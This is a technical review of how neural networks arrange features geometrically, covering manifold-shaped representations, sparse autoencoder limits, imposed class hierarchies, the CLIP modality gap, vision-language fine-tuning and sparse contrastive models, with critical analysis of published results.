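Goodfire tested larger moves in a small model that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley. The model's representations of the car's position lay along a curve. Moving a representation along the curve made the predicted car roll smoothly, while moving it straight across produced garbled pictures or made the car jump to another place. Goodfire also found an addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that computes with circular representations of numbers, including for questions about days and months. Changing the circles changed the model's behaviour. These interventions give better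 evidence than the plots do that the networks use the shapes.

This creates a problem for methods that search only for straight directions, such as sparse autoencoders. Goodfire found a curved shape in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The sparse autoencoder features that reconstruct this shape have labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Words related to absorption/absorbance". None of the labels is about rhyme, though each may fit a small part of the curve.

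Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an autoencoder's directions can represent a shape. In compact capture, the same few directions reconstruct every point of the shape. In shattering, separate directions cover separate small regions. In dilution, many directions cover overlapping regions of different sizes. Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in real models. On artificial data with known shapes, capture was best when the autoencoder used about four directions at a time.

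An autoencoder that reconstructs the representations accurately must preserve the shape, even though someone who reads the features one at a time won't see it. The researchers recovered several shapes by grouping features that tend to activate together or to exclude each other. They caution that they have not established that real representations form manifolds in the strict mathematical sense.

The same problem affects relations between separate features. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out that features may share dimensions because they are related, like the days of the week. Features may also share dimensions to save space, as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" can because they rarely occur together. In the paper's example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails lie on a line perpendicular to that plane. A method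 that returns these five features as separate directions leaves out the grouping.

The triangle is itself a simplex, so equal spacing can be right when every pair of classes is related in the same way. But the distances can't show whether rock beats scissors or scissors beats rock, because the triangle's mirror image has the same distances and reverses the cycle. Equal spacing alone therefore doesn't encode the cyclic rule by which each gesture beats another, although Ivanov and colleagues say that the arrangement does.

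### Prescribing a hierarchy or independence

A designer who knows how classes are related can impose those relations on the features. In *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness*, Tucker and Shah (2022) gave each set of labels its own learned prototypes. The prototypes in a set span a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space, which Tucker and Shah call a concept subspace. For example, two prototypes for "animal" and "vehicle" span a line.

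To represent a hierarchy, the designer makes two subspaces parallel, so that moving a representation towards "animal" also moves it towards "cat" and "dog". To make two properties independent, the designer puts their subspaces at right angles. Moving a loan applicant's representation from "male" to "female" then doesn't change its relative distances to "approve" and "refuse" within the decision subspace, and only that part of the representation affects the decision.

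The loss includes a measure of alignment. If *q*_1, …, *q*_m and *r*_1, …, *r*_n are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, then

alignment = (1/*mn*) Σ_i Σ_j (*q*_i · *r*_j)²

A positive weight on this term pushes the subspaces towards right angles, and a negative weight towards being parallel. The measure runs from 0 to 1 for two lines. Tucker and Shah give that range for all subspaces, but two identical planes score only 1/2, because two of the four pairs of vectors have a cosine of 1 and the other two a cosine of 0.

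They imposed the hierarchy of CIFAR-100's 20 official groups. Their network reached 76% accuracy on the classes and 85% on the groups, compared with 71% and 80% for an earlier hierarchical prototype network without the alignment term. They also built a tree from each network by joining nearby prototypes. Their network's tree needed about 11 changes to match the official hierarchy, and the earlier network's needed 165. This confirms that training produced the prescribed hierarchy, but the group labels were part of the training data, so it doesn't show that the official groups match the resemblances an image network would find without those labels.

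Imposing independence can greatly reduce accuracy when the data contain a dependence. In another experiment, eight volunteers each reached to place a bolt in one of eight holes, and the network predicted the hole from one second of hand movement. Without constraints it was right 81% of the time, but a trained network could also identify the volunteer more than 60% of the time. To protect privacy, Tucker and Shah put the subspaces for hole and volunteer at right angles, and accuracy on the holes fell to 41%. Adding a parallel subspace for left and right, which is related to the hole, raised it to 55%. People probably reach for the same hole in different ways, so information about who was moving helped the prediction.

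### Letting the data supply the relations

A more recent method doesn't require the designer to know the relations. *Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026) requires the arrangement of a layer's units to match that of the inputs, a property it calls coherence. If the inputs form a circle, for example, each unit should respond to one arc of it, and the units together should cover the whole circle.

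The method measures the spread of the inputs that activate a unit. It averages the representations of all inputs, weighted by the square of the unit's activation, and then computes the weighted mean squared distance from that average. Suppose a unit responds equally to two inputs and to nothing else. The result is 0.01 if their representations are 0.2 apart and 25 if they are 10 apart. A penalty that only encourages units to respond rarely would treat these cases alike. The method applies the same measure to the units that respond to each input. Another term checks that each input has at least one unit that describes it well and that each unit is needed for at least one input.

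The group trained autoencoders on handwritten sixes at 72 angles. With the coherence penalty, every unit responded mainly to one range of angles, compared with 63% of units with an ordinary sparsity penalty and 44% with neither penalty. Reconstruction error was about the same in all three cases.

With rotated threes and sevens, however, the outcome depended on the random starting point. In some runs the two digits stayed separate, while in others they merged into a single circle of angles and the units no longer distinguished three from seven. Both results satisfy the coherence criterion. Adding a sparsity penalty reliably kept the digits apart. The method therefore avoids imposing a false hierarchy but may not preserve the relation the designer cares about.

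In a small language model, the method made about 88 of the 256 units in the word embeddings interpretable, compared with none in a control version. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether each unit's ten most strongly activating words shared a category. The control kept the activations non-negative but had no sparsity penalty, so the comparison doesn't show that coherence works better than sparsity here. Gaukstad and colleagues expect little benefit in ordinary classifiers, because cross-entropy training removes most of the within-class structure that the method would preserve.

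### Whether a wrong hierarchy is worse than a simplex

A defender of the simplex can reply that it avoids suggesting false resemblances. Suppose a designer pairs cat with ship and dog with truck, using the earlier arrangement with *a*² = 0.8. Cat and ship then have a cosine of 0.6, so they look similar in the plot only because she paired them. An inspector who knows that a designer imposed a simplex will ignore its distances, but she may mistake an imposed hierarchy for a finding about the network. Tucker and Shah themselves warn that malicious actors could impose undesirable relations between concepts.

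This reply is convincing only if the inspector knows where the geometry came from. If she doesn't, equal spacing falsely implies that cats resemble trucks as much as they resemble dogs. The modular addition task shows that equal spacing can also conflict with what the network needs to compute.

Measuring accuracy is unlikely to reveal that a hierarchy of classes is wrong. Large networks can memorise random labels, so they can probably learn features that place cats near ships, and the rotation tests suggest that the arrangement of the class means has little effect on accuracy. The bolt experiment was different because independence required the network to ignore information it had been using. A designer who imposes a hierarchy therefore needs a separate check, such as comparing the hierarchy with the class means of an ordinary network trained on the same images.

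The inspector can also check residual variation, which works better with a simplex. If individual cat photographs vary strongly towards "dog" and hardly at all towards "truck", the network still encodes the resemblance that the class means omit. In a simplex, variation along the cat mean contributes equally to the components along all the other class means, so a stronger component towards "dog" stands out. In the hierarchy that pairs cat with ship, the same variation has a large component towards "ship", which the inspector would have to subtract first. The check needs measurable residuals, and a collapsed classifier may have much smaller ones than the models that Avidan and colleagues studied.

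## What image and text training does to feature geometry

Models trained on images and captions use a caption where an image classifier uses a label from a fixed list of classes. A second network computes each caption's position, so the targets move during training, as the image positions do.

### Learning from pairs

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector of length one in the same space. Contrastive training pulls an image and its own caption together and pushes the image away from other captions. For a batch of *N* pairs with image vectors *x*_i and caption vectors *y*_i, the loss for matching images to captions is

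*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ_i log [ exp(*x*_i · *y*_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(*x*_i · *y*_j/τ) ]

A second term does the same for matching captions to images, and the full loss is the average of the two. Each term is an ordinary cross-entropy loss that uses the vectors from the other modality as the classifier's weights. After training, CLIP can sort photographs into new classes by comparing each one with captions such as "a photo of a cat".

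The temperature τ sets how much small differences in cosine similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the only other caption in the batch. At τ = 1, the right caption gets a probability of 51%. At τ = 0.01, the value CLIP reaches by the end of training, the right caption gets more than 99%.

The loss never compares two images or two captions with each other. An image has to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, but it can be even closer to other images.

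### A gap between images and captions

In CLIP, images are typically closer to each other than to captions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP's images and captions lie in completely separate regions of the shared space. They called this the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average caption vector. On 5,000 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset, the gap was 0.82, out of a maximum possible distance of 2. They found similar gaps in models that pair text with video, medical images or amino-acid sequences.

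The toy tetrahedron shows how a gap between images and captions can coexist with a perfect arrangement of classes. Suppose its four corners have length 1, and each image sits at its class's corner, shifted by +1 along a new axis, while each caption sits at the same corner, shifted by −1. All eight vectors then have a squared length of 2. The dot product is 1 − 1 = 0 for an image and its own caption, −1/3 − 1 = −4/3 for an image and another class's caption, and −1/3 + 1 = 2/3 for two images of different classes.

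| Pair | Cosine with the shift | Cosine without it |
|---|---|---|
| Image and its own caption | 0 | 1 |
| Image and another class's caption | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| Two images of different classes | 0.33 | −0.33 |

Retrieval works perfectly because every image has a cosine of 0 with its own caption and −0.67 with the others. The images form an exact simplex after the average image is subtracted, and so do the captions after the average caption is subtracted. But a cat photograph is closer to the photographs of dogs, trucks and ships than to the caption "a cat", so a nearest-neighbour search over images and captions together would return those three photographs first.

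### Measuring whether the class geometry survives

Whether a class geometry appears to survive image and text training can therefore depend on centring, because the same vectors can form a distorted simplex before centring and a perfect one after it.

Pooling the two modalities completely hides the gap. If the inspector treats each image and its caption as two members of one class, the class means are the tetrahedron's corners, so NC2 is perfect. NC1 is also perfect, even though the two points in each class are 2 apart, because all the variation within a class lies along the new axis, which the usual form of NC1 ignores.

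Centring each modality separately avoids both errors but can miss a third. If the captions for cat and dog swap places, the images and the captions each still form a simplex, but retrieval fails for both classes. To show convincingly that the geometry survives, a report therefore has to include the shape of each modality, the size of the offset between them, and how well matching pairs agree after centring.

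Two common measures of the offset can give conflicting results. They are the distance between the image and caption averages, and how often a linear classifier can tell images from captions. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) reports an experiment in which the distance was only 0.06 but the classifier was right every time. A shift of ±0.03 in the tetrahedron would also give a distance of 0.06, and would leave matching pairs with a cosine of 0.998. An offset of that size would hardly affect a nearest-neighbour search.

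### Whether the starting weights cause the gap

Liang and colleagues argued that random starting weights create the gap between modalities and that training then fails to close it. They found that an untrained network squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, the outputs for two images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and the cone also appeared when the inputs were random noise. Random networks without non-linear functions showed little of this narrowing. Each new set of random weights produced a different cone, so two encoders start apart even if they process the same data.

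Later experiments show that a gap can form during training even when the two encoders' outputs overlap at the start. Fahim and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and gave both encoders the same 2,048 photographs. They shifted the second encoder's outputs so that the two sets overlapped before training. After 1,200 epochs, the training loss was 0.00 and the two sets were perfectly separable. The small distance reported above comes from this experiment.

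Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs of distorted copies of handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the two encoders' average vectors ended up 0.75 apart. At 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07, and at high temperatures a linear classifier did no better than chance at identifying which encoder had produced a vector. A gap can therefore form without different starting weights, although they may still contribute to the one in CLIP.

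### Temperature and mismatched pairs

*Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (Yaras, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the temperature matters so much. In its model, every image vector has an extra coordinate γ and every caption vector has −γ, and the other coordinates shrink to keep each vector's length at one. The shifted tetrahedron, with its vectors scaled to length one, is the case γ = 1/√2.

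The extra coordinate lowers every cosine between an image and a caption by γ², a shift that cancels out of the loss. Shrinking the other coordinates multiplies all differences between cosines by 1 − γ². A gap therefore affects the loss exactly as a higher temperature would. The shifted tetrahedron has the same loss at τ = 0.5 as the unshifted one has at τ = 1.

Once every image is closest to its own caption, larger differences lower the loss, so closing the gap helps, by an amount that depends on τ. For the four classes at τ = 1, closing the gap lowers the loss from 0.93 to 0.58. At τ = 0.01, the loss is below 10⁻²⁷ with or without the gap, so closing it makes practically no difference. The same may be true of the fine-tuning runs by Fahim and colleagues, who fixed τ at 0.01, so a loss of 0.00 doesn't mean that the vectors have reached the best arrangement.

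CLIP also learns its temperature, and lowering it reduces the loss faster than closing the gap does. Yaras and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the gap then stays above a bound proportional to 1/(log *t*)², where *t* is the training time. If *t* counts steps, the bound falls to half its step-10,000 value at about step 450,000. When they trained a CLIP model from scratch on 2,048 pairs for 10,000 steps, the gap shrank about as fast as this bound.

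Early in training, many images are closer to a wrong caption than to their own, which creates pressure to widen the gap instead of closing it. For example, if one image is closer to its own caption by 0.05 and another is closer to the wrong caption by 0.05, their losses at τ = 0.01 are about 0.01 and 5.01. Halving both differences, as the shift in the tetrahedron does, changes the losses to about 0.08 and 2.58, so the total falls by nearly half. Widening the gap therefore reduces the loss from mistakes. At τ = 1, halving the differences barely changes the total.

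Yaras and colleagues proved that, for this reason, random starting positions widen the gap early on. An earlier test by Liang and colleagues fits this explanation. According to Mager and colleagues, the loss rose when Liang's group pushed CLIP's images and captions towards each other at a low temperature, but not at higher temperatures or without the mismatched pairs.

Mager and colleagues attribute the gap between modalities to the loss itself. They argue that if some pairs stay mismatched, training at a low temperature reduces the loss by drawing all the similarities towards their average. This explains why the similarities become nearly equal, but not why the modalities separate, since the similarities would also be nearly equal if every image and caption were at the same point. To explain the separation, they also have to assume that the average similarity stays well below 1. They initially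 hypothesised that temperature was not the cause, but their results make a low temperature a condition for the gap, so the loss and temperature explanations are less opposed than they sound.

They also tested the effect of raising the temperature in a real model by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO twice, once with a learned temperature near 0.01 and once with a schedule that raised it to 0.70.

| Measure | Low temperature | High temperature |
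|---|---|---|
| Distance between averages | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Right caption ranked first | 75.8% | 49.7% |
| ImageNet accuracy without further training | 51.9% | 15.5% |
| Precision of a linear probe for objects in the image | 18.2% | 70.5% |

Closing the gap this way made objects much easier to decode with a linear probe but made the model much worse at its own task. Part of the probe's improvement may come from its training. The probe learned alongside the encoders at a fixed learning rate, and low temperatures pack the classes into a narrow region, where a probe needs larger weights to separate them. Changing the temperature also affected much more than the gap, so the table doesn't show that the gap itself helps retrieval. The next section covers attempts to close the gap with a constraint.

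### Captions that leave things out

Schrodi and colleagues, whose work Yaras and colleagues discuss, proposed that the gap between image and text embeddings arises because images and captions contain different amounts of information. A photograph of a dog on a beach shows the breed, the weather and the colour of the sand, while its caption may be only "a dog on a beach". Many photographs fit that caption, so it doesn't determine which details the text encoder should represent.

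Unequal information can't be necessary for a gap, since Fahim and colleagues got a small one from pairs of identical photographs. But it could enlarge the gap in models like CLIP. Vague captions make it harder to match each image to its own caption, and in the other accounts, persistent mismatches favour a wider gap. Yaras and colleagues object that this explanation has empirical support but no theory, though their own account of mismatches may supply part of one.

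### What the loss favours at its minimum

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that contrastive training tends to close the gap. They proved that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the encoders, the loss is lowest when each image coincides with its caption and the pairs spread evenly over the sphere. If each modality has to stay in a cone, moving the two cones to the same centre still lowers the loss, so they conclude that the cones do not cause the gap.

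These theorems describe the minimum of the loss, so they are compatible with the work on temperature, which describes what training reaches in practice. In the shifted tetrahedron at τ = 0.01, the loss is still above its minimum, but by too little to move the vectors.

Yi and colleagues attribute the real gap to dimension collapse, in which each modality's representations vary in only some of the available dimensions. They prove that if image and caption representations are confined to two different hyperplanes through the origin, the gap converges to the smallest angle allowed between the hyperplanes, and matching pairs can't align perfectly. In CLIP, they find directions in which the centred image or caption representations don't vary at all.

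That finding is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems. In the shifted tetrahedron, the centred images and centred captions vary in the same three of the four dimensions. Both modalities have collapsed, but there is no angle between their subspaces that could account for the gap, which lies along the one direction in which neither varies. Dimension collapse may therefore allow a gap without determining its size. Fahim and colleagues found that CLIP's training closes the gap when the shared space has only three dimensions, possibly because such a space leaves few directions unused.

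### Giving sight to a language model

Many current systems add vision to a language model that has already learned from text. An image encoder divides a picture into patches, and a small network called a projector converts them into vectors that the language model can process as if they were words. Further training teaches the model to answer questions about pictures. The encoder often comes from CLIP, but the language model trains on predicting text, not on a contrastive loss.

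Two studies compared sparse-autoencoder directions in language models before and after this training. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaVA-MORE, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. Both studies started with a sparse autoencoder for the original language model and continued training it on activations from the vision-language model, using 50,000 pairs of images and questions. Because the second autoencoder starts as a copy of the first, each of its directions should correspond to the direction with the same number in the first. The cosine between the two measures how far the direction has rotated.

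The groups selected directions that had rotated strongly and were active when the model was given an image. These "adapted" directions made up about 5% of the dictionary for LLaVA-MORE, 20% for PaliGemma 2 and 13% for the third model. The selection rule doesn't support the conclusion that vision reshaped four times as much of PaliGemma 2 as of LLaVA-MORE.

The rule counts a direction as strongly rotated if its cosine is in the lowest 25% for that model. A quarter of the directions therefore always meet this condition, even if hardly anything has rotated, and no model can score above 25%. The models' scores differ only because of the second condition, which requires a direction's mean squared activation to exceed a cutoff.

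| Model | Adapted directions | Share of the most rotated quarter that were active |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | 5% | 20% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 20% | 80% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 13% | 52% |

If rotation were unrelated to vision and half of all directions passed the activity test, the rule would select 12.5% of them, close to the figure for InternVL3.5-2B. The number that pass also depends on the autoencoder. PaliGemma 2's autoencoder has half as many directions as LLaVA-MORE's and uses a different rule to activate them, so the same cutoff may not be comparable between the two.

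"Strongly rotated" is also a relative label. In PaliGemma 2, it covers the quarter of directions with the lowest cosines, those below 0.881, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. A direction at that threshold still has 78% of its squared length along the old direction. Some of the rotation may come from chance in the autoencoder's training. When Batra and colleagues repeated that training with a different random seed, about 16% of the directions had a cosine below 0.9 between the two runs. This comparison includes the chance variation of both runs, so the chance drift of a single run from the original should be smaller. Continuing to train the autoencoder on the original language model with the same questions would show how much rotation occurs without vision.

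A direction can also be active when an image is present without responding to the image. Naghashyar and colleagues measured activity on the words of the question, not on the image patches, so a direction that responds only to the word "left" could pass. Batra and colleagues checked for this by keeping the question the same and changing the image, which lowered the average activity of the directions they had selected.

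Interventions give better evidence that some of these directions matter. Batra and colleagues looked for directions that were more active on questions about spatial relations and stayed active when a neutral prompt replaced the question. In PaliGemma 2, removing a direction for "right side of" lowered accuracy on examples of that relation by 31 percentage points and hardly affected general questions about images. Removing each of the ten leading directions lowered accuracy by 12 points on average, compared with 0.5 for random directions. The 12-point average is somewhat inflated, because these ten directions had the largest effects and the group tested each on the examples that activated it most.

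The rotation and activity conditions helped to find specific directions. Without them, removing the selected directions lowered accuracy on general questions by 24 to 26 points, so the search had picked out directions that the model needs in general. But when the search used these conditions without a check on neutral prompts, removing the directions it selected lowered spatial accuracy by only 1 point. A direction may therefore rotate without the model using it for vision, so the 5%, 20% and 13% don't measure the share of features that the model uses for vision.

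### Why dictionaries split by modality

Researchers who train one sparse autoencoder on both images and captions often find that many of its features respond only to images or only to captions. One feature may respond to photographs of cats and another to the word "cat". This could mean that the network has two separate concepts, but a modality gap can produce the same split even when the network uses one concept for both.

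The shifted tetrahedron shows why. One dictionary has a direction for each of the four classes and one for each modality. It represents a cat photograph with two features, "cat" and "image", each with an activation of 1, so the activations add up to 2. Another dictionary has eight directions, one for each combination of class and modality, such as "cat image" and "cat caption". It represents the same photograph with one feature, whose activation is √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly. A sparse autoencoder's training penalises either the number of active features or the sum of their activations, and both are lower with the second dictionary.

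A split dictionary needs 2*K* directions for *K* classes instead of *K* + 2, so a split is more likely when the dictionary has spare capacity. With a shift of ±0.03, an autoencoder could leave out the offset and represent both modalities with four directions at very little error.

Matching the image features of a split dictionary to its text features by direction would fail here. "Cat image" has a cosine of 0 with "cat caption" and 0.33 with "dog image", so its closest match is "dog image". Checking which features are active for an image and its caption would work better. Another option is to subtract each modality's average before training the autoencoder, after which four directions suffice for both modalities in the toy example. In a real model, some features would still be separate because they occur in only one modality, such as blur in images or verb tense in text.

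Language models with added vision have a related problem that depends on the layer. In LLaVA-MORE, Naghashyar and colleagues trained some dictionaries only on image patches and others only on words. The word dictionaries stayed close to those of the original language model at every layer, while the patch dictionaries differed strongly from them in the early layers and aligned with them in the later ones. Apparently, the projector's output doesn't match the language model's directions for words at first, and the model brings the two closer together over later layers. A dictionary from an early layer may therefore make images and words look much more separate than they are in later layers.

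## Prescribed geometry in image and text models

Suppose a designer trains the toy network to put its images at the corners of a tetrahedron, then trains it further on captions. Saying that this geometry "survives" the further training can mean three things, each of which needs its own test.

The pattern may still be measurable within each modality. After separate centring, the image class means and the caption class means should each still form a tetrahedron.

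The two modalities may share the pattern, so that captions about cats lie at the same corner as photographs of cats. The swapped cat and dog captions from the previous section pass the test within each modality but fail this test across modalities.

If a network uses the imposed tetrahedron, moving an image's vector from the cat corner to the dog corner changes the answer from cat to dog. A model can fail this test even if it passes the others. For example, a language model with added vision receives a vector for each patch of the picture, so it may not use the final image vector, where the designer imposed the tetrahedron.

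A geometry can pass all three tests even if it has moved from where the designer put it. A tetrahedron can turn so that cat moves to dog's corner, dog to truck's and truck to cat's, while ship stays in place. If both modalities turn together, every angle and every match remains correct, but a monitor that uses the direction originally assigned to "dog" now responds to cats. The designer therefore also has to compare the class means with the original prototypes.

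### Weights that sum to one

Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, constrain the representations of models already trained on two modalities. They freeze FLAVA, a model of images and text, and LAION-CLAP, a model of sound and text, and train an adapter on top of each. The adapter is a small network that processes both modalities and ends in a softmax, so every representation becomes a list of positive numbers that add up to one. The set of all such lists is the probability simplex.

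The probability simplex is a region, whereas the simplex ETF of neural collapse is a set of *K* vectors. With three numbers the region is a triangle, and a representation can lie anywhere inside it, for example at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The triangle's corners form a simplex ETF after centring, but the method uses no class labels and assigns no class to a corner. Wedenborg and colleagues also constrain the mixture weights of their polytopes to a probability simplex.

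Training is contrastive, but it compares the two lists in a pair using half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries instead of cosine similarity. For (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), this distance is 0.2.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the constraint closes the modality gap because image and caption vectors must distribute the same total across the same coordinates. They contrast this with cosine similarity, which doesn't change when all the vectors rotate together. But rotating images and captions together doesn't change the gap between them either, so this invariance can't cause the gap.

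The constraint also allows a gap between images and captions. Suppose each cat photograph puts half its budget on a "cat" coordinate and half on an "image" coordinate, while each cat caption puts half on "cat" and half on "caption". The distance is 0.5 between a photograph and its own caption and 1 between a photograph and any other class's caption, so retrieval is perfect even though the averages for the two modalities are 0.71 apart. Any narrowing of the gap therefore comes from training, and its extent has to be measured.

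The table gives their results for COCO. The relative gap is the distance between the modality averages divided by the typical distance of a representation from its own modality's average. The retrieval columns give NDCG@10, which is higher when the right item ranks nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Adapter on FLAVA | Gap | Relative gap | Finding images | Finding captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
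| None | 0.810 | 1.00 | 0.630 | 0.529 |
| Linear | 0.647 | 0.732 | 0.711 | 0.644 |
| Linear, softmax | 0.021 | 0.475 | 0.691 | 0.593 |
| Two-layer | 0.411 | 0.438 | 0.688 | 0.615 |
| Two-layer, softmax | 0.012 | 0.239 | 0.686 | 0.606 |

The abstract's claim that the gap falls by 97% to 99% refers to the first column of numbers, and most of that fall is a change of scale. Dividing the gap by the relative gap gives the spread of each modality, which is 0.88 for the linear adapter and 0.044 with the softmax. The gap shrank about thirtyfold while the spread shrank about twentyfold, so the gap relative to the spread fell by 35%. On Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, the relative gap of the two-layer adapter rose from 0.277 to 0.324. ReTreever, a more elaborate adapter with attention, did better, with relative gaps of 0.221 on COCO and 0.129 on Flickr30k.

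The softmax also lowers retrieval quality somewhat on images. All the adapters beat the frozen model, but the best scores on both image datasets come from adapters without a softmax. On sound, the softmax adapters match or beat the others more often. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the constraint's effect, because the softmax adapters also use a different similarity score and, on the image datasets, inputs that are not scaled to length one.

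The probability simplex automatically passes the test within each modality, because a softmax only produces points on the simplex. The retrieval scores show that the modalities share the coordinates to some extent, because retrieval uses only these coordinates and matches a caption to its image only if the two put weight in similar places. An inspector still can't tell from these results what coordinate 17 stands for, or whether it stands for the same thing in images and captions. Gupta and colleagues call the representation interpretable in their conclusion but did not measure interpretability.

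### Equal spacing among related classes

A simplex ETF appears in work on prompt tuning, which adapts CLIP to a new set of classes by learning a few extra input vectors while CLIP's weights stay frozen. In CLIP, each class has one caption vector, which acts as its prototype. One method, NPT, pushes all the caption vectors towards equal spacing to help with rare classes. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) object that this erases the similarities between classes that CLIP has learned, in *Cluster-Aware Neural Collapse Prompt Tuning for Long-Tailed Generalization of Vision-Language Models*.

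The method first sorts the classes into clusters according to the frozen model's caption vectors, then adds three terms to the loss. The first term encourages equal spacing only within each cluster. The second pulls each image towards its class's caption vector. The third keeps each caption vector near its position in the frozen model, because equal spacing alone would let the whole arrangement rotate.

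For a cluster of *k* classes, the spacing term penalises any difference between the cosine of each pair of class vectors and −1/(*k* − 1). With 16 animals in a cluster, the target is about −0.07. If training reached it exactly, the 16 vectors would form a simplex ETF and add up to zero. The cosines between "truck" and the 16 animals would then average zero, so the animals would on average be slightly less similar to each other than to "truck".

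If fully optimized, the spacing term would therefore reverse the closeness of related classes rather than preserve it. Guo and colleagues plot the cosines between 96 classes and report that their method keeps the variation between clusters that global spacing removes. Any remaining closeness within clusters must come from the other terms and from training that stops before reaching the target.

The gains in accuracy over NPT are modest. The table gives the average score over 11 datasets after training on half of each dataset's classes. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the trained and new classes.

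| Smallest class relative to largest | Spacing all classes (NPT) | Spacing within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| 25% | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| 6% | 71.8 | 72.5 |

The largest gain is on balanced data, where no class is rare. Since the two methods differ in more than the spacing, the table can't show how much the clusters contribute. Guo and colleagues also report that their method often halves the variance between random seeds compared with global spacing, and they attribute this to the term that holds the caption vectors in place.

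That term matters more for readability than the spacing does, because it gives each class an approximate location that people can look up in the frozen model before tuning begins. However, that location comes from CLIP's original training, not from the designer.

On the three tests, the plots cover the captions but not the images. Pulling the image vectors towards the caption vectors should make the two modalities share the arrangement, but accuracy doesn't show how closely they match, because a model can be accurate despite a modality gap. The model labels an image by comparing it with the caption vectors, so it does use them.

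### Sparsity from the start

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) train a model from the beginning on 2.2 billion image and caption pairs. They impose a form on the representation without deciding what its parts mean. The model is CLIP with a ReLU after the last step and a representation 72 times as wide, with 55,296 units instead of 768.

The ReLU makes the representation sparse because the contrastive loss pushes an image away from captions that don't match it. Because the ReLU leaves no negative activations, the lowest cosine is 0, and two vectors reach it only when they share no active units. Training therefore favours giving unrelated inputs separate units. In smaller trial runs, the wider layer raised accuracy only with the ReLU, and two methods that forced sparsity more directly were less accurate.

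The same argument explains why the units should respond to both images and text. If the model had separate units for "cat image" and "cat caption", as a sparse autoencoder can, a photograph of a cat and its caption would share no active units and have a cosine of 0, the same as a mismatched pair. Qin and colleagues found that most units do respond to both, even after only 1% of training.

They trained two sparse models and a dense one for comparison.

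| Measure | Dense | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Average of six image tests, including ImageNet | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Right image ranked first for a COCO caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Right caption ranked first for a COCO image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Sparsity reduced performance slightly in classification and more in retrieval. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is because a sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions usually mention several things. They leave open whether the sparse models' gains come from sparsity or from the wider layer, which adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters.

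The measure of interpretability was Clarity, the average similarity between images that activate the same unit, measured with OpenAI's original CLIP. On 800,000 web images, the sparser model scored 0.557 and the better of two published sparse autoencoders scored 0.509, against a baseline of 0.422 for the whole dataset. The corresponding scores on ImageNet were 0.559, 0.521 and 0.485.

This is weaker evidence for imposing sparsity during training than it looks. Qin and colleagues did not fit the autoencoders to their own dense model. One was fitted to a smaller CLIP model, so the comparison also changes the network and its training data. Sparsity alone may also raise clarity, because a unit that responds to fewer images can more easily respond only to similar ones. The sparser model had about 281 active units per web image, compared with about 1,008 for the better autoencoder.

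Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) make a fairer comparison in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*. They fitted two small networks of similar size to the same pretrained CLIP model, one a sparse autoencoder and the other a non-negative network with a contrastive loss. Their score compares the inputs that activate a unit most with random inputs, and a higher score means the unit responds more consistently.

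| Representation | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.113 | 0.451 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.120 | 0.244 |
| Non-negative contrastive network | 0.161 | 0.592 |

The contrastive version does better on both, which supports the approach of Qin and colleagues. But Yan and colleagues fitted it after CLIP's training ended. The advantage may therefore come from combining a contrastive loss with non-negative units, and a designer may not need to impose that combination during the original training.

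Sparse CLIP does not assign concepts to units in advance, so Qin and colleagues named the units after training by finding which of 98,619 words activate each one most. What a unit responds to can also change completely during training. One unit responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and then to the footballer David Beckham. So a name given to a unit at an early checkpoint may be wrong by the end of training.

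Their steering experiment is relevant to two of the three tests. They connected the sparser image encoder to Llama 3.1 8B, which they prompted to name the main subject of each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Before each picture's representation reached the language model, they switched off the units that the *text* encoder activates most for the correct label, then raised the units that it activates most for a randomly chosen wrong label. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the wrong one.

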